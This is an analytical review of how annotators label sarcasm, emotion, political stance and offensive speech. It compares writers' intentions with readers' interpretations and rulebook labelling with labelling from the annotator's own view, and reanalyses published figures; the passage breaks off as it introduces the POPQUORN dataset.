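Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that "I love morning classes" could express joy or annoyance. Only the writer knows which, yet datasets for training sarcasm detectors have mostly relied on hashtags such as #sarcasm or on annotators' judgement, and these two methods often disagree. Oprea and Magdy (2019) report in *iSarcasm* that annotators of one older dataset saw tweets with the sarcasm hashtags removed, and judged that 58% of the tweets that had carried one were not sarcastic.

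Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones from their own accounts. The writers had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, to prevent people from writing them just for the fee. A linguist then read the sarcastic tweets and rejected those with an unclear explanation. The 1,236 responses yielded 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

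One writer thanked an author "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The writer explained that the author had berated them in front of a large audience over whether they were really flying to Singapore afterwards. Someone who had not been there would have had little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

Three annotators labelled each tweet in a test set, and a majority vote decided the result.

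| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets (26 of 87). Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 45% were sincere according to their writers. That share is high largely because the sample had over four times as many sincere tweets as sarcastic ones. Annotators misread only 13% of the sincere tweets, and with equal numbers of each kind, the same error rates would bring the 45% down to about 16%.

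Ordinary inconsistency between annotators explains part of the mismatch. Pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39, while the table shows a kappa of about 0.51 between the majority vote and the writers. The vote evidently cancelled out some individual mistakes.

Another part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what sarcasm is. One writer joked that the worst thing about giving up cigarettes was meeting old schoolmates in a vape shop. The linguist classed this as overstatement, and an annotator could easily get the joke without calling it sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy could have tested this by asking annotators to pick the plain rewrite that matched each tweet, but they only asked for a label.

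Somebody else also judged the writers' labels. Cleaning the data removed more than a third of the tweets submitted as sarcastic and only one of the others. Many of the rejected tweets probably came from people who just wanted the fee, but a subtle joke with a clumsy explanation would have been removed too.

Oprea and Magdy then tested seven sarcasm classifiers, all small neural networks that predate today's language models. The classifiers had achieved F-scores (F1) as high as 0.874 on datasets labelled by hashtag or by annotators. On the writers' labels, none scored above 0.364, while the human annotators scored 0.616. A program that called every tweet in the test set sarcastic would have scored about 0.32, only slightly below the best classifier.

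The main text of *iSarcasm* leaves unclear whether Oprea and Magdy retrained the classifiers on writers' labels before testing them, so the low scores don't establish that the classifiers had learned readers' idea of sarcasm instead of writers'. If the classifiers were retrained, the low scores may be due more to the subtlety of the tweets and to having fewer than 700 sarcastic examples to learn from.

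### Which readers understand which writers

Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, tested whether readers guess a writer's intention better when they resemble the writer. The tweets came from 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34. Some readers had the same background as the writer. Others differed in age (over 45), gender, country or native language, or in age, gender and country together. Readers first saw only the text. In a second version of the task, they opened the tweet on Twitter and could look at the writer's profile and other tweets. The table gives the F-scores.

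| Readers | British women's tweets: text only | British women's tweets: on Twitter | American men's tweets: text only | American men's tweets: on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same background | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.498 |
| Different age | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Different gender | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.548 | 0.552 |
| Different country | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.476 | 0.502 |
| Not native English speakers | 0.549 | 0.591 | 0.430 | 0.506 |
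| Different age, gender and country | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.404 | 0.498 |

Readers with a different background mostly erred by seeing sarcasm where none was intended. Older American men recognised the British women's sarcasm about as often as young British women did (62% and 63% of the time). But when the older men called a tweet sarcastic, they were right only 46% of the time, compared with 65% for the young women. Fluent non-native speakers made the same kind of mistake with both groups of writers.

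Age made a clear difference only for the British women's tweets. Country had no significant effect in either group, although the paper's abstract lists it as influential. The evidence on gender is weak. Young American women gave 57 correct labels out of 90 for the American men's sarcasm, and young American men gave 46 out of 90. The study made so many comparisons that chance could easily produce one result like that.

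Most of the gaps between readers shrank when they could see the tweet on Twitter, and only the effect of readers' age on how well they read British women remained significant by F-score. Young British women found more of each other's sarcasm this way (72% instead of 63%), but they did no better overall because they also labelled more non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic, perhaps because people who look for signs of sarcasm tend to find them. No group scored above 0.65 in either version, so matching annotators to writers would leave most of the problem unsolved.

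### Irony in five varieties of English

Irony depends on shared expectations, which might differ between countries with the same language. Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit for *EPIC* (the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus), 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seventy-four annotators from the same five countries judged whether the replies were ironic, usually with five annotators per reply. Two thirds of the replies had at least one dissenting annotator.

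The majority vote matched some annotators better than others. The average kappa between an annotator's labels and the majority's was 0.49 for white annotators and 0.41 for Asian annotators. It was 0.50 for Irish annotators and 0.41 for Indian annotators, a difference that narrowly missed significance. These gaps arise partly because 47 of the 74 annotators were white, which gave white annotators as a group more influence on the majority vote.

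Frenda and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's labels and compared the classifiers' predictions for the same replies. The predictions matched for 88% to 97% of replies between nationalities, 85% between men and women, and 71% to 87% between generations. Age seems to matter more than country, as it did for the British women's sarcasm. But the classifier for the oldest generation was trained on labels from just three people, and the lowest figures come from comparisons with it. The national classifiers matched the overall gold labels poorly, so they may agree mainly because they seldom predicted irony.

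The corpus has no labels from the people who wrote the replies, so it can show that an Indian and an Irish annotator interpreted a reply differently, but not which of them understood what the writer meant. Frenda and colleagues also left open whether annotators agree more about replies from their own country. Such a pattern would be better evidence of local understanding than a comparison over all 3,000 replies. The corpus's successor, *MultiPICo* (2024), covers several languages and again showed significant disagreement between demographic groups.

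### Feelings behind a text

Annotators can misjudge a writer's feelings even when the writer is being literal. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers thought the writer had felt sad, but the writer had felt proud. These readers also assumed that the writer had little control over the situation, whereas pride went with a sense of being in control. Psychologists call such judgements *appraisals*. They also include a person's view of who was responsible for an event, whether it was fair and whether it helped them reach a goal.

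Yeo and Jaidka, in *Understanding Annotator Perception* (2025), compared writers' and readers' accounts of appraisals, emotions and plans, using 1,400 reviews of expensive products and services. The reviewers had rated their own emotions and 20 appraisals, and said whether they intended to recommend the purchase or buy again. Yeo and Jaidka then trained 365 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the same things from the text. Two workers rated each review.

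Readers' ratings matched writers' ratings moderately at best. Readers did fairly well at judging how pleasant the experience had been, how fair it was and whether it had served the buyer's goals. They did worst at judging how far the buyer held circumstances responsible, and they often left questions about outside responsibility and future expectations unanswered. For the buyers' plans, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.47.

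These correlations don't show the direction of the errors, because readers' ratings could all be one point too high and still correlate perfectly with the writers' ratings. Sun, Gross and colleagues' *CAREBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 first-person accounts of recent emotional events, provides some evidence on direction. Five readers rated each of 500 accounts. On the whole, they overestimated how urgent the events had felt, named fewer emotions than the writers did and rated negative emotions as slightly weaker. A few emotions, including loneliness, panic and guilt, were relatively more prominent in the readers' labels. A chatbot had assembled the accounts from the writers' answers to its questions, mostly in their own words, but the accounts may still have lacked some of the clues in ordinary writing.

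Readers who shared a writer's background were also only slightly better at identifying the writer's emotions. Li and colleagues asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer had an average F-score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for readers who differed in at least two of these. The long list of emotions made low scores likely, since a reader who chose "joy" for a post its writer had marked "excitement" got no credit. Some posts also contained few clues. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki, adding a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

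Models trained on readers' guesses are worse at predicting what writers report about themselves. Yeo and Jaidka trained a small language model to predict the emotions that writers had reported. Its F-score was 0.64 when trained on readers' ratings and 0.71 when trained on the writers' own. Using readers' ratings instead of writers' also lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in predicting whether customers intended to recommend the product or buy again.

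More surprisingly, models also predicted readers' ratings less accurately than writers' ratings, even though the readers, like the models, had only the text to go on. For pleasantness, the best F-score was 0.58 for readers' ratings and 0.74 for writers'. A likely reason is that the readers' label averaged only two people's ratings, which makes it noisy.

### Guessing a writer's politics

In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), Joseph, Shugars and colleagues had annotators label tweets by 1,129 Americans for the writers' views on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and Covid vaccines, then compared the labels with the writers' own survey answers. Among people whose survey answers weren't neutral, labels such as "pro-Trump" and "anti-mask" matched those answers more than 90% of the time. But the annotators almost never identified the neutral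 people as neutral.

The survey's categories explain some of this, since being "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral. Annotators could also mistake a complaint for a political position. Many parents tweeted that teaching their children at home was exhausting. An annotator might take this as opposition to lockdowns, but many of these parents supported lockdowns as a health measure.

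Annotators' own politics can affect which side they think a writer is on. In *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) showed 158 American crowdworkers pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or other subject. In each pair, one post came from a user active in left-leaning forums and the other from a user active in right-leaning ones. The workers chose which post was more likely to have a left-leaning (or right-leaning) author. Their agreement over 630 pairs was low (alpha = 0.39).

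Left-leaning and right-leaning workers differed most from each other, especially about prominent figures such as Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi. Workers were also less likely to attribute an abusive post about an opponent to their own side. For example, when a post called Biden a "pedophile", right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think a right-leaning person wrote it. Shen and Rosé suggest that people want to look good even when the task is not about them. The workers may also have known their own side mostly through people who don't talk that way. Either way, because there were 89 left-leaning workers and 43 right-leaning ones, gold labels set by a simple majority vote would probably attribute more of the abuse to the right than labels from a balanced group would.

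The effect of experience seemed less clear. Workers who followed election news agreed with each other slightly more (0.39) than those who did not (0.34), and Shen and Rosé conclude that familiarity with political talk on Reddit may make people's judgements more consistent. But Reddit users who were unfamiliar with the political forums had a higher alpha (0.43) than those who knew them (0.39), the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

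A language model trained to rank the posts had an F-score of 0.69 against labels based on the writers' forum activity, but only 0.57 against the workers' majority choices, where guessing would score about 0.50. Forum activity is only a rough sign of someone's politics, because people also join forums to argue. Still, the result suggests that workers relied on associations that the model could not learn from the words.

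### From a sentence to a political label

Naming the speaker gives annotators one less thing to guess, but they may still have to work out why the speaker said something. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) studied this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods published in advance, first in the Netherlands and then in the United States. About 2,000 people in each country read four statements and said whether the party behind each one was in favour, was against or had taken no stance. Some statements gave a clear position and others were vague. Half of the experimental conditions named the party, and the other half called it "X".

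One vague American statement was "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". Literally, this is a claim about numbers and proposes no policy. To label the party's position on immigration, an annotator has to ask why a party would mention the numbers. Someone who knows that Republicans generally want tighter borders will probably take the statement as a warning and choose "against". Without the party's name, it could come from a party that wants a wall or one that wants more money for shelters, so "no stance" is the natural choice, and participants usually chose it when the statement came from "X". They read a position into all the other vague statements, even with the party's name hidden.

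The wording probably explains the difference. The other vague statements said that something, such as carbon policy, should be different, which sounds like criticism even when the speaker is unknown. In an exploratory analysis, people read 85% of vague statements as taking a position when the party's name was shown, and still read 80% that way when it was hidden.

"Against" may be an accurate label for the Republicans, but the annotator inferred it from knowledge of the party, not from the sentence. A classifier trained on labels like this could learn that any mention of large numbers of immigrants signals opposition to immigration. It would then mislabel a charity's appeal for beds that used the same words.

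Participants' own politics mattered much less than they had in the Reddit study. Almost everyone understood the clear statements, and the distance between a participant's views and the party's made practically no difference to whether the participant identified positions correctly. For vague statements, this distance had small effects that varied with the country and the definition of a position. Van der Velden and colleagues are inconsistent about political knowledge. Their conclusion describes a clear effect of knowledge on how people read vague statements, but they also say their results did not support the hypothesis that knowledgeable people read more into such statements.

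### When to label intention and when to label effect

When a label is meant to describe the writer, it should capture the writer's intention. A company that wants to know whether customers will buy again should prefer customers' own answers to annotators' guesses, and a counselling service needs to know how its users feel, not how they come across. Oprea and Magdy recommend considering the author's intention when mining opinions and the audience's possible interpretations when detecting hate speech. Van der Velden and colleagues make the same distinction between research on a text's author and research on its audience. Annotators who study bias in newspapers may need a strict shared definition of a political position, whereas a study of how news affects voters needs to record what different voters understood.

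Intention is a poor target for labels meant to protect readers. Someone can repeat an ethnic stereotype as a compliment and still hurt the people it describes, who may leave the discussion despite the writer's good intentions. Intention might still matter when deciding whether to ban the writer. A platform could reasonably hide a comment because of its effect and send the writer an explanation instead of a ban, but it would need separate labels for effect and intention.

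Projects may choose to label readers' reactions because it is convenient. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites earlier research in which annotators agreed more when they labelled emotion from the reader's perspective. Higher agreement makes the data look better, but it doesn't justify using readers' reactions if the purpose is to find out what writers felt.

Writers' own accounts of what they meant are not always reliable either. Paul Chambers had an obvious interest in telling the courts that his airport tweet was a joke, and the High Court looked at other evidence as well as his word. Someone accused of racism has a similar reason to say they were being ironic. Writers without such a motive can also give doubtful answers. Li and colleagues found many posts that showed clear signs of emotion but that their writers had labelled "neutral". The researchers had no way to verify what the writers had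 felt. Some may have answered carelessly, while others may have written more warmly than they felt, as people often do online.

When writers are available, a project can collect labels from both writers and readers. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) describes a corpus in which people responded to imagined situations and rated how sarcastic their own responses were from 1 to 6. Other people rated the same responses on the same scale. With both sets of ratings, a developer can train one system to estimate what writers meant and another to predict how readers will interpret it.

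## Labelling for oneself, for others or by a rulebook

Labels meant to protect readers depend on which readers the annotator has in mind. A project can settle this in its instructions by asking annotators to report their own reaction or to predict someone else's. It can also give them written criteria and tell them to ignore reactions. The choice affects the labels. Workers who judged tweets in African American English said more often that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them.

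Many instructions leave the audience vague. Schouten and colleagues told annotators to mark a Reddit comment as toxic if it "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic", without specifying who might perceive it that way. In a later question, they asked how much the comment's author seemed to want what the comment implied. Annotators therefore had to imagine how an unspecified reader might react for one answer and what the writer wanted for another.

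### Predicting what other people find offensive

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested how well Americans can predict what people with other political leanings find offensive. They collected 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that contained the word "abortion", 600 that contained "gun" and a general sample of 1,110. The general sample deliberately mixed easy and hard cases. Nine automatic classifiers mostly agreed that a third of its comments were harmless and another third offensive, and they disagreed on the rest.

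Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents to rate how offensive they found a comment, then to predict how offensive members of the other two groups would find it. They call this predicted reaction *vicarious offense*. Because 66% of the workers in a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk were Democrats, the main study reserved places so that the 20 annotators for each comment included at least six from each group. One comment demanded prison for Donald Trump and everyone else associated with "the insurrection". Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but Independents did not.

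The table gives Cohen's kappa between one group's majority label and the actual majority reaction of another group. The "own" columns use the labelling group's own reactions, and the "predicted" columns use its predictions.

| Labelling group | Group whose reaction counts | General: own | General: predicted | Abortion: own | Abortion: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
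| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were both the least understood group and the worst at understanding others. On the general comments, predictions about Republicans had an average kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for Independents and 0.42 for Democrats. These gaps are small given that the margin of error for a single kappa, with 1,110 comments, is about 0.05 in either direction.

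A larger problem is that a group's predictions of another group's reactions were hardly more accurate than its own reactions. On the general comments, both matched the other group's reactions about equally well (0.39 on average). On abortion, the predictions were worse in all six cases. Republicans and Independents reacted fairly similarly to comments about abortion but predicted each other's reactions poorly. They may have exaggerated their differences, though kappa does not measure the direction of the mistakes.

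Groups could also agree on a wrong prediction. Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but neither group's predictions matched Democrats' reactions better than chance. On the general comments, Democrats' and Independents' predictions about Republicans matched each other (0.49) more closely than either group's matched Republicans' reactions. A moderation team with no Republicans could therefore agree on what offends Republicans and often be wrong.

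The results for comments about guns are harder to interpret. Every pair of groups had close to zero agreement, both on their own reactions and on their predictions. Weerasooriya and colleagues attribute this to deep disagreement over a sensitive issue. But political opponents would normally agree that some comments are insulting and others are not, so careless answers or a very uneven split between the labels may also have contributed.

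### Agreement within and between political groups

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the YouTube labels in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, comparing individual annotators instead of majorities. They measured agreement within each political group using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between groups using cross-replication reliability, a similar measure that compares only people from different groups.

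| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Independents agreed most, both with each other and with outsiders, and Republicans agreed least among themselves. Republicans also had the lowest internal alpha in a second dataset, of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Pandita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each party contains some people who take offence easily and that Independents include fewer of them.

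These values are all low, so two members of the same party would often disagree about a comment. Annotators told to answer "as a Republican would" therefore have to predict a reaction that Republicans often do not have in common.

The reanalysis also weakens the conclusion that Republicans are the worst predictors. Republicans' predictions about Independents matched Independents' actual ratings better (0.17) than Democrats' predictions did (0.15), the reverse of the earlier result for general comments. This is probably because about half of the full dataset concerns abortion or guns, where Democrats predicted Independents' reactions especially badly. Predictions about Republicans were still the least accurate on average, so the conclusion that others misjudge Republicans most is somewhat better supported.

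Pandita and colleagues hoped that annotators who predict another group's ratings well could save money by reducing the number of annotators a project needs from that group. Independents seem the best candidates. The agreement between their predictions and Republicans' ratings was 0.16, slightly higher than the agreement among Republicans themselves, but this mostly reflects how little Republicans agreed with each other. Pandita and colleagues also warn against relying on Independents where people use coded insults that most readers would not notice.

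Their significance tests also warrant caution. When they removed 25 annotators who rarely agreed with others, seven significant results disappeared and seven new ones appeared, about as many as chance would produce. Agreement rose, but this was almost inevitable because the method scores annotators by how much they agree with others.

### The annotator's own view or a rulebook

Projects can avoid predictions by asking annotators only for their own view or by giving them a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. In *descriptive annotation*, annotators apply their own beliefs, so the labels are like survey answers. In *prescriptive annotation*, they must all apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive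 labels, while a platform enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones.

Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets follow neither approach fully and serve neither purpose well. One is the Davidson dataset of tweets. Its annotators had a short definition of hate speech, but it depended partly on what they thought the writer intended. As a result, others can't interpret the labels as a survey of people's beliefs, and the labels don't consistently reflect one belief either.

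To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had 60 annotators label 200 posts from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not hateful. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions. The own-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what others might think. The rulebook group used detailed guidelines to judge whether the post met "the criteria for hate speech" and was told to disregard personal feelings. A control group answered the same question as the rulebook group but had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

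| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rulebook | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the own-view group, which suggests that its members filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The rulebook's detail may not explain the whole difference in agreement, because only the rulebook group was also told to judge objectively.

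The posts were unusually difficult because Röttger and colleagues chose only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. The new annotators all lived in the United Kingdom, whereas the Davidson dataset contains many tweets in African American English. Some may have known little about how speakers of the dialect use its words.

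### Why agreement does not make a rule right

The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied the rulebook in much the same way, but not whether its rules are right. Suppose one rulebook classes every slur as hate speech and another exempts friendly greetings. Careful annotators could reach a kappa near 1 with either rulebook, yet the two rulebooks would lead to opposite labels for a gay man greeting his friends with a slur.

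In the experiment itself, for example, the original majority votes had labelled exactly 100 of the 200 posts hateful. The published agreement figures imply that the less common label made up only about 17% of the rulebook group's answers, so the group's majority vote must have differed from the original one on roughly a third of the posts or more. The original labels were shaky because each rested on a single vote, but the rulebook group's higher agreement does not by itself make its labels more accurate.

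Agreement between annotators helps show whether a rulebook is working. If they disagree, someone has misapplied the rulebook or it doesn't cover the case, and the project team can correct the label or improve the rule. When annotators label according to their own views, disagreement may instead reflect a sincere difference of belief, which needs no correction.

The two approaches also call for different treatment of disagreement. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, considers a single gold label appropriate when all annotators are supposed to apply the same rule, but counterproductive when the aim is to record different views. At least 48 of the datasets it covers used a simple majority vote. More than half reported no demographic information about their annotators. If the labels in such a dataset reflect annotators' own views, its users cannot tell whose view won the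 vote.

### Assumptions in the instructions

When a project uses a rulebook, labels still depend on assumptions about speakers and readers, but the rulebook's author makes many of them in advance for all the annotators. If the guidelines class a word as an insult regardless of who uses it, the author has in effect decided that friendly uses are insults too, and an annotator who recognises a use as friendly is supposed to label it an insult anyway.

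A study's author may also influence how annotators apply the rules. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy. Each batch contained four test items that should receive a positive label. The study's first author verified these items and reviewed every annotator's answers to them. This is a reasonable way to catch inattentive workers, but an annotator who understood the policy differently could also fail the test.

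A written rule at least lets other people examine and challenge its assumptions, provided they can read it, and outsiders may not be able to. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators reached the press in 2021 through a whistleblower. Even when the rules are published, a dataset usually does not show which rule produced which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline behind every label and identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required this. This record would let a developer who found a faulty rule look up the labels that depended on it.

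Examples in the instructions can influence annotators too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets used to test language understanding. Crowdworkers had written questions for these datasets after reading examples, usually fewer than 20. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common pattern of words in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' own questions.

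On average, about 73% of the examples followed the most common pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In a dataset about the duration of events, every example used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions, although they could have used "for how much time" or "what is the duration". Sometimes a pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. In Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

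Some of these patterns may be natural ways to ask such questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore had people write questions for two of the datasets without seeing any examples, and the patterns became much less common. This is good evidence that the examples had influenced the original workers.

The repeated patterns also affected language models. Parmar and colleagues trained models on questions that followed the common pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. The smaller models averaged an F1 score of 55.9 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed the gaps. These models are old, but a test full of the same patterns could still make a system look better than it is.

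The crowdworkers in this research wrote questions rather than labelled text, so the percentages do not apply directly to labels for hate speech or toxicity. But examples in a labelling guide could also narrow what annotators look for. If a guide's only examples of hate speech are crude insults from strangers, annotators may look for similar posts and overlook a polite remark that degrades a minority. The solved examples in the 2019 experiment on African American English may have had a similar effect.

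Instructions can also change labels by asking about a fact instead of a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people labelled the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something broke a rule based on those facts. Models trained on the factual labels were therefore less accurate at reproducing human judgements about the rule. A yes to "Does this post contain an insult?" does not necessarily mean the annotator thinks the post breaks a rule against insults. In the YouTube study, even a comment's audience could find it offensive without wanting it removed. Members of each political group wanted to ban only 17% to 23% of the general comments their group found offensive.

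### When annotators may not infer who is speaking

A rulebook can forbid annotators to guess the speaker's identity. Such guesses often rely on stereotypes, but some labels depend on who is speaking. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, used this rule when labelling 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Three members of the research team served as annotators for each language. They could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot say" when asked whether a clip contained toxicity.

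The three annotators first labelled the clips separately, and all agreed on 66% of them. They then reviewed the majority votes and discussed the clips that anyone had flagged. After this, 40 clips were labelled "cannot say" because the annotators agreed that the clips lacked the information they needed. Another eight were labelled "no consensus" because the annotators could not agree on a label.

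Reclaimed words were a typical reason for "cannot say". In one English clip, someone called a man "your below average" followed by the n-word ending in -a. Whether this was an insult depended on who was speaking, which the annotators were not allowed to infer. In another clip, someone called the listeners "fuckers", perhaps as a joke between friends. The annotators also had difficulty with passages that a speaker might have been reading aloud or quoting. They eventually labelled as toxic a biblical demand to hand over wicked people for execution, even though they recognised the source.

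The undecidable clips made up only about 2% of the collection, so most labels did not depend on the speaker's identity. That 2% also includes clips that were undecidable for other reasons, since each clip lasted only two to eight seconds and many broke off mid-sentence. The share would presumably be higher in a collection of posts with slurs.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may distort the labels for some dialects. If "cannot say" is the usual answer for reclaimed words, a dataset will give a classifier few examples of their harmless use. Developers who discard undecided items would remove African American English more often than other varieties. Without a "cannot say" option, annotators would have to choose between toxic and harmless, and either answer would imply something about the speaker, whom they were not supposed to imagine.

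The same problem returned when Bell and colleagues tested classifiers. They counted any flag on the 48 undecided clips as a false positive, which treats the clips as harmless even though the annotators had declined to say so. The MuTox classifier flagged none of these clips when it had both the audio and a transcript, but flagged some when it had only the transcript. Bell and colleagues see this as evidence that access to audio helps, but Detoxify, which uses only text, also flagged none.

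Audio makes the rule hard to follow. A voice can reveal a speaker's likely age, gender or region before the listener decides whether to consider those traits, and a classifier that has not been instructed to ignore the same cues can pick them up too.

### Asking annotators how their background matters

A project can ask annotators how their background affects their judgements, instead of telling them to ignore it. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers from Prolific. They call the method *reflexive annotating*, after a practice in which social scientists examine how their position influences their research.

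The workers first stated their ethnicity, gender and whether they had a disability, then described how these had affected their lives. Next they rated the fairness of two short texts. One was a job advertisement for an assistant to the managers of a technology company. It asked for a recent graduate with native English and "impeccable grooming", and especially encouraged women to apply. The other advertised luxury skincare products. After rating each text, the workers highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked these to the parts of their identity that had influenced their view, and explained why.

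The same person could draw on different parts of her background for different texts. Arzberger and colleagues report that one Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement's reference to a male-dominated team of executives, and her ethnicity when she objected that the skincare advertisement treated non-white skin as inferior. A dataset that listed her only as a Black woman would not show which of these she considered relevant to each label.

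Workers also wrote about experiences they had not had. One man said he had never faced discrimination when applying for a job but could imagine being upset by it. Others acknowledged limits to their knowledge. For example, a white man said he had trouble relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a woman said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

Two women interpreted the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" in the skincare advertisement differently. One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. (The advertisement printed in the preprint does not contain this phrase, so the workers seem to have seen another version.) Their explanations show a difference that a fairness score could not, though the first woman's answer describes how she felt more than whether she thought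 the text was fair.

Some workers reconsidered their judgement as they wrote. A woman who had rated the job advertisement "very fair" later observed that requiring native English could exclude bilingual people who spoke it perfectly. The study does not report how many people changed their minds. The researchers asked in interviews whether workers would have liked to change their ratings, which suggests that the task did not let them. If so, her stored label would still be "very fair", contradicting her explanation.

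The explanations do not reliably show what caused each rating. One woman argued that expensive products exclude people with low incomes, but linked her comment only to her gender. More importantly, the task included questions that encouraged all workers to think about ethnicity, gender and disability before they saw the texts. No comparison group worked without these questions, so the study cannot show whether workers' backgrounds would have influenced them anyway or whether the questions prompted them to look for a connection.

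The method was also slow. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts, which at £9 an hour cost about £4.80 per person. In the YouTube study, the median worker rated 30 comments in 23 minutes, or about 46 seconds per comment, including the predictions for other groups. Some of the 32 minutes went on introductory questions that a longer task would need only once, but explaining every judgement would still be expensive for a dataset of thousands of texts.

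It also demanded more of the workers than ordinary labelling does. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one man said that remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional", and a white woman described feeling guilty about her advantages. Other workers wrote very little, and one man's entire explanation for a passage was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to withdraw from a demanding task, but the workers may have been in a hurry.

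One interviewee hesitated to share personal information until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass it on. Her concern was reasonable even though the study did not use names. A worker's ethnicity, disability and account of a childhood experience may each be harmless to publish, but together they could allow someone to recognise the worker.

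## How much of the disagreement background explains

Researchers can also estimate the influence of background without asking annotators to explain themselves. They have people with different traits label the same texts, then compare disagreement between groups with disagreement between individuals. Many of the earlier cases used texts likely to divide people, such as posts with slurs or tweets in African American English. More ordinary comments and emails are a better guide to how much disagreement a typical project should expect from annotators' age, gender, race or education.

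### Group differences in POPQUORN

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. They recruited the annotators through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on a similar scale. Another 459 answered reading questions by highlighting words in a passage, and the remaining 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite.

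To compare groups, Pei and Jurgens used a mixed-effects model, the kind of regression that Sap and colleagues had applied to posts in African American English. For the offensiveness task, the model is:

rating of comment *i* by annotator *j* = *b*₀ + *b*(gender) + *b*(race) + *b*(age) + *b*(education) + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

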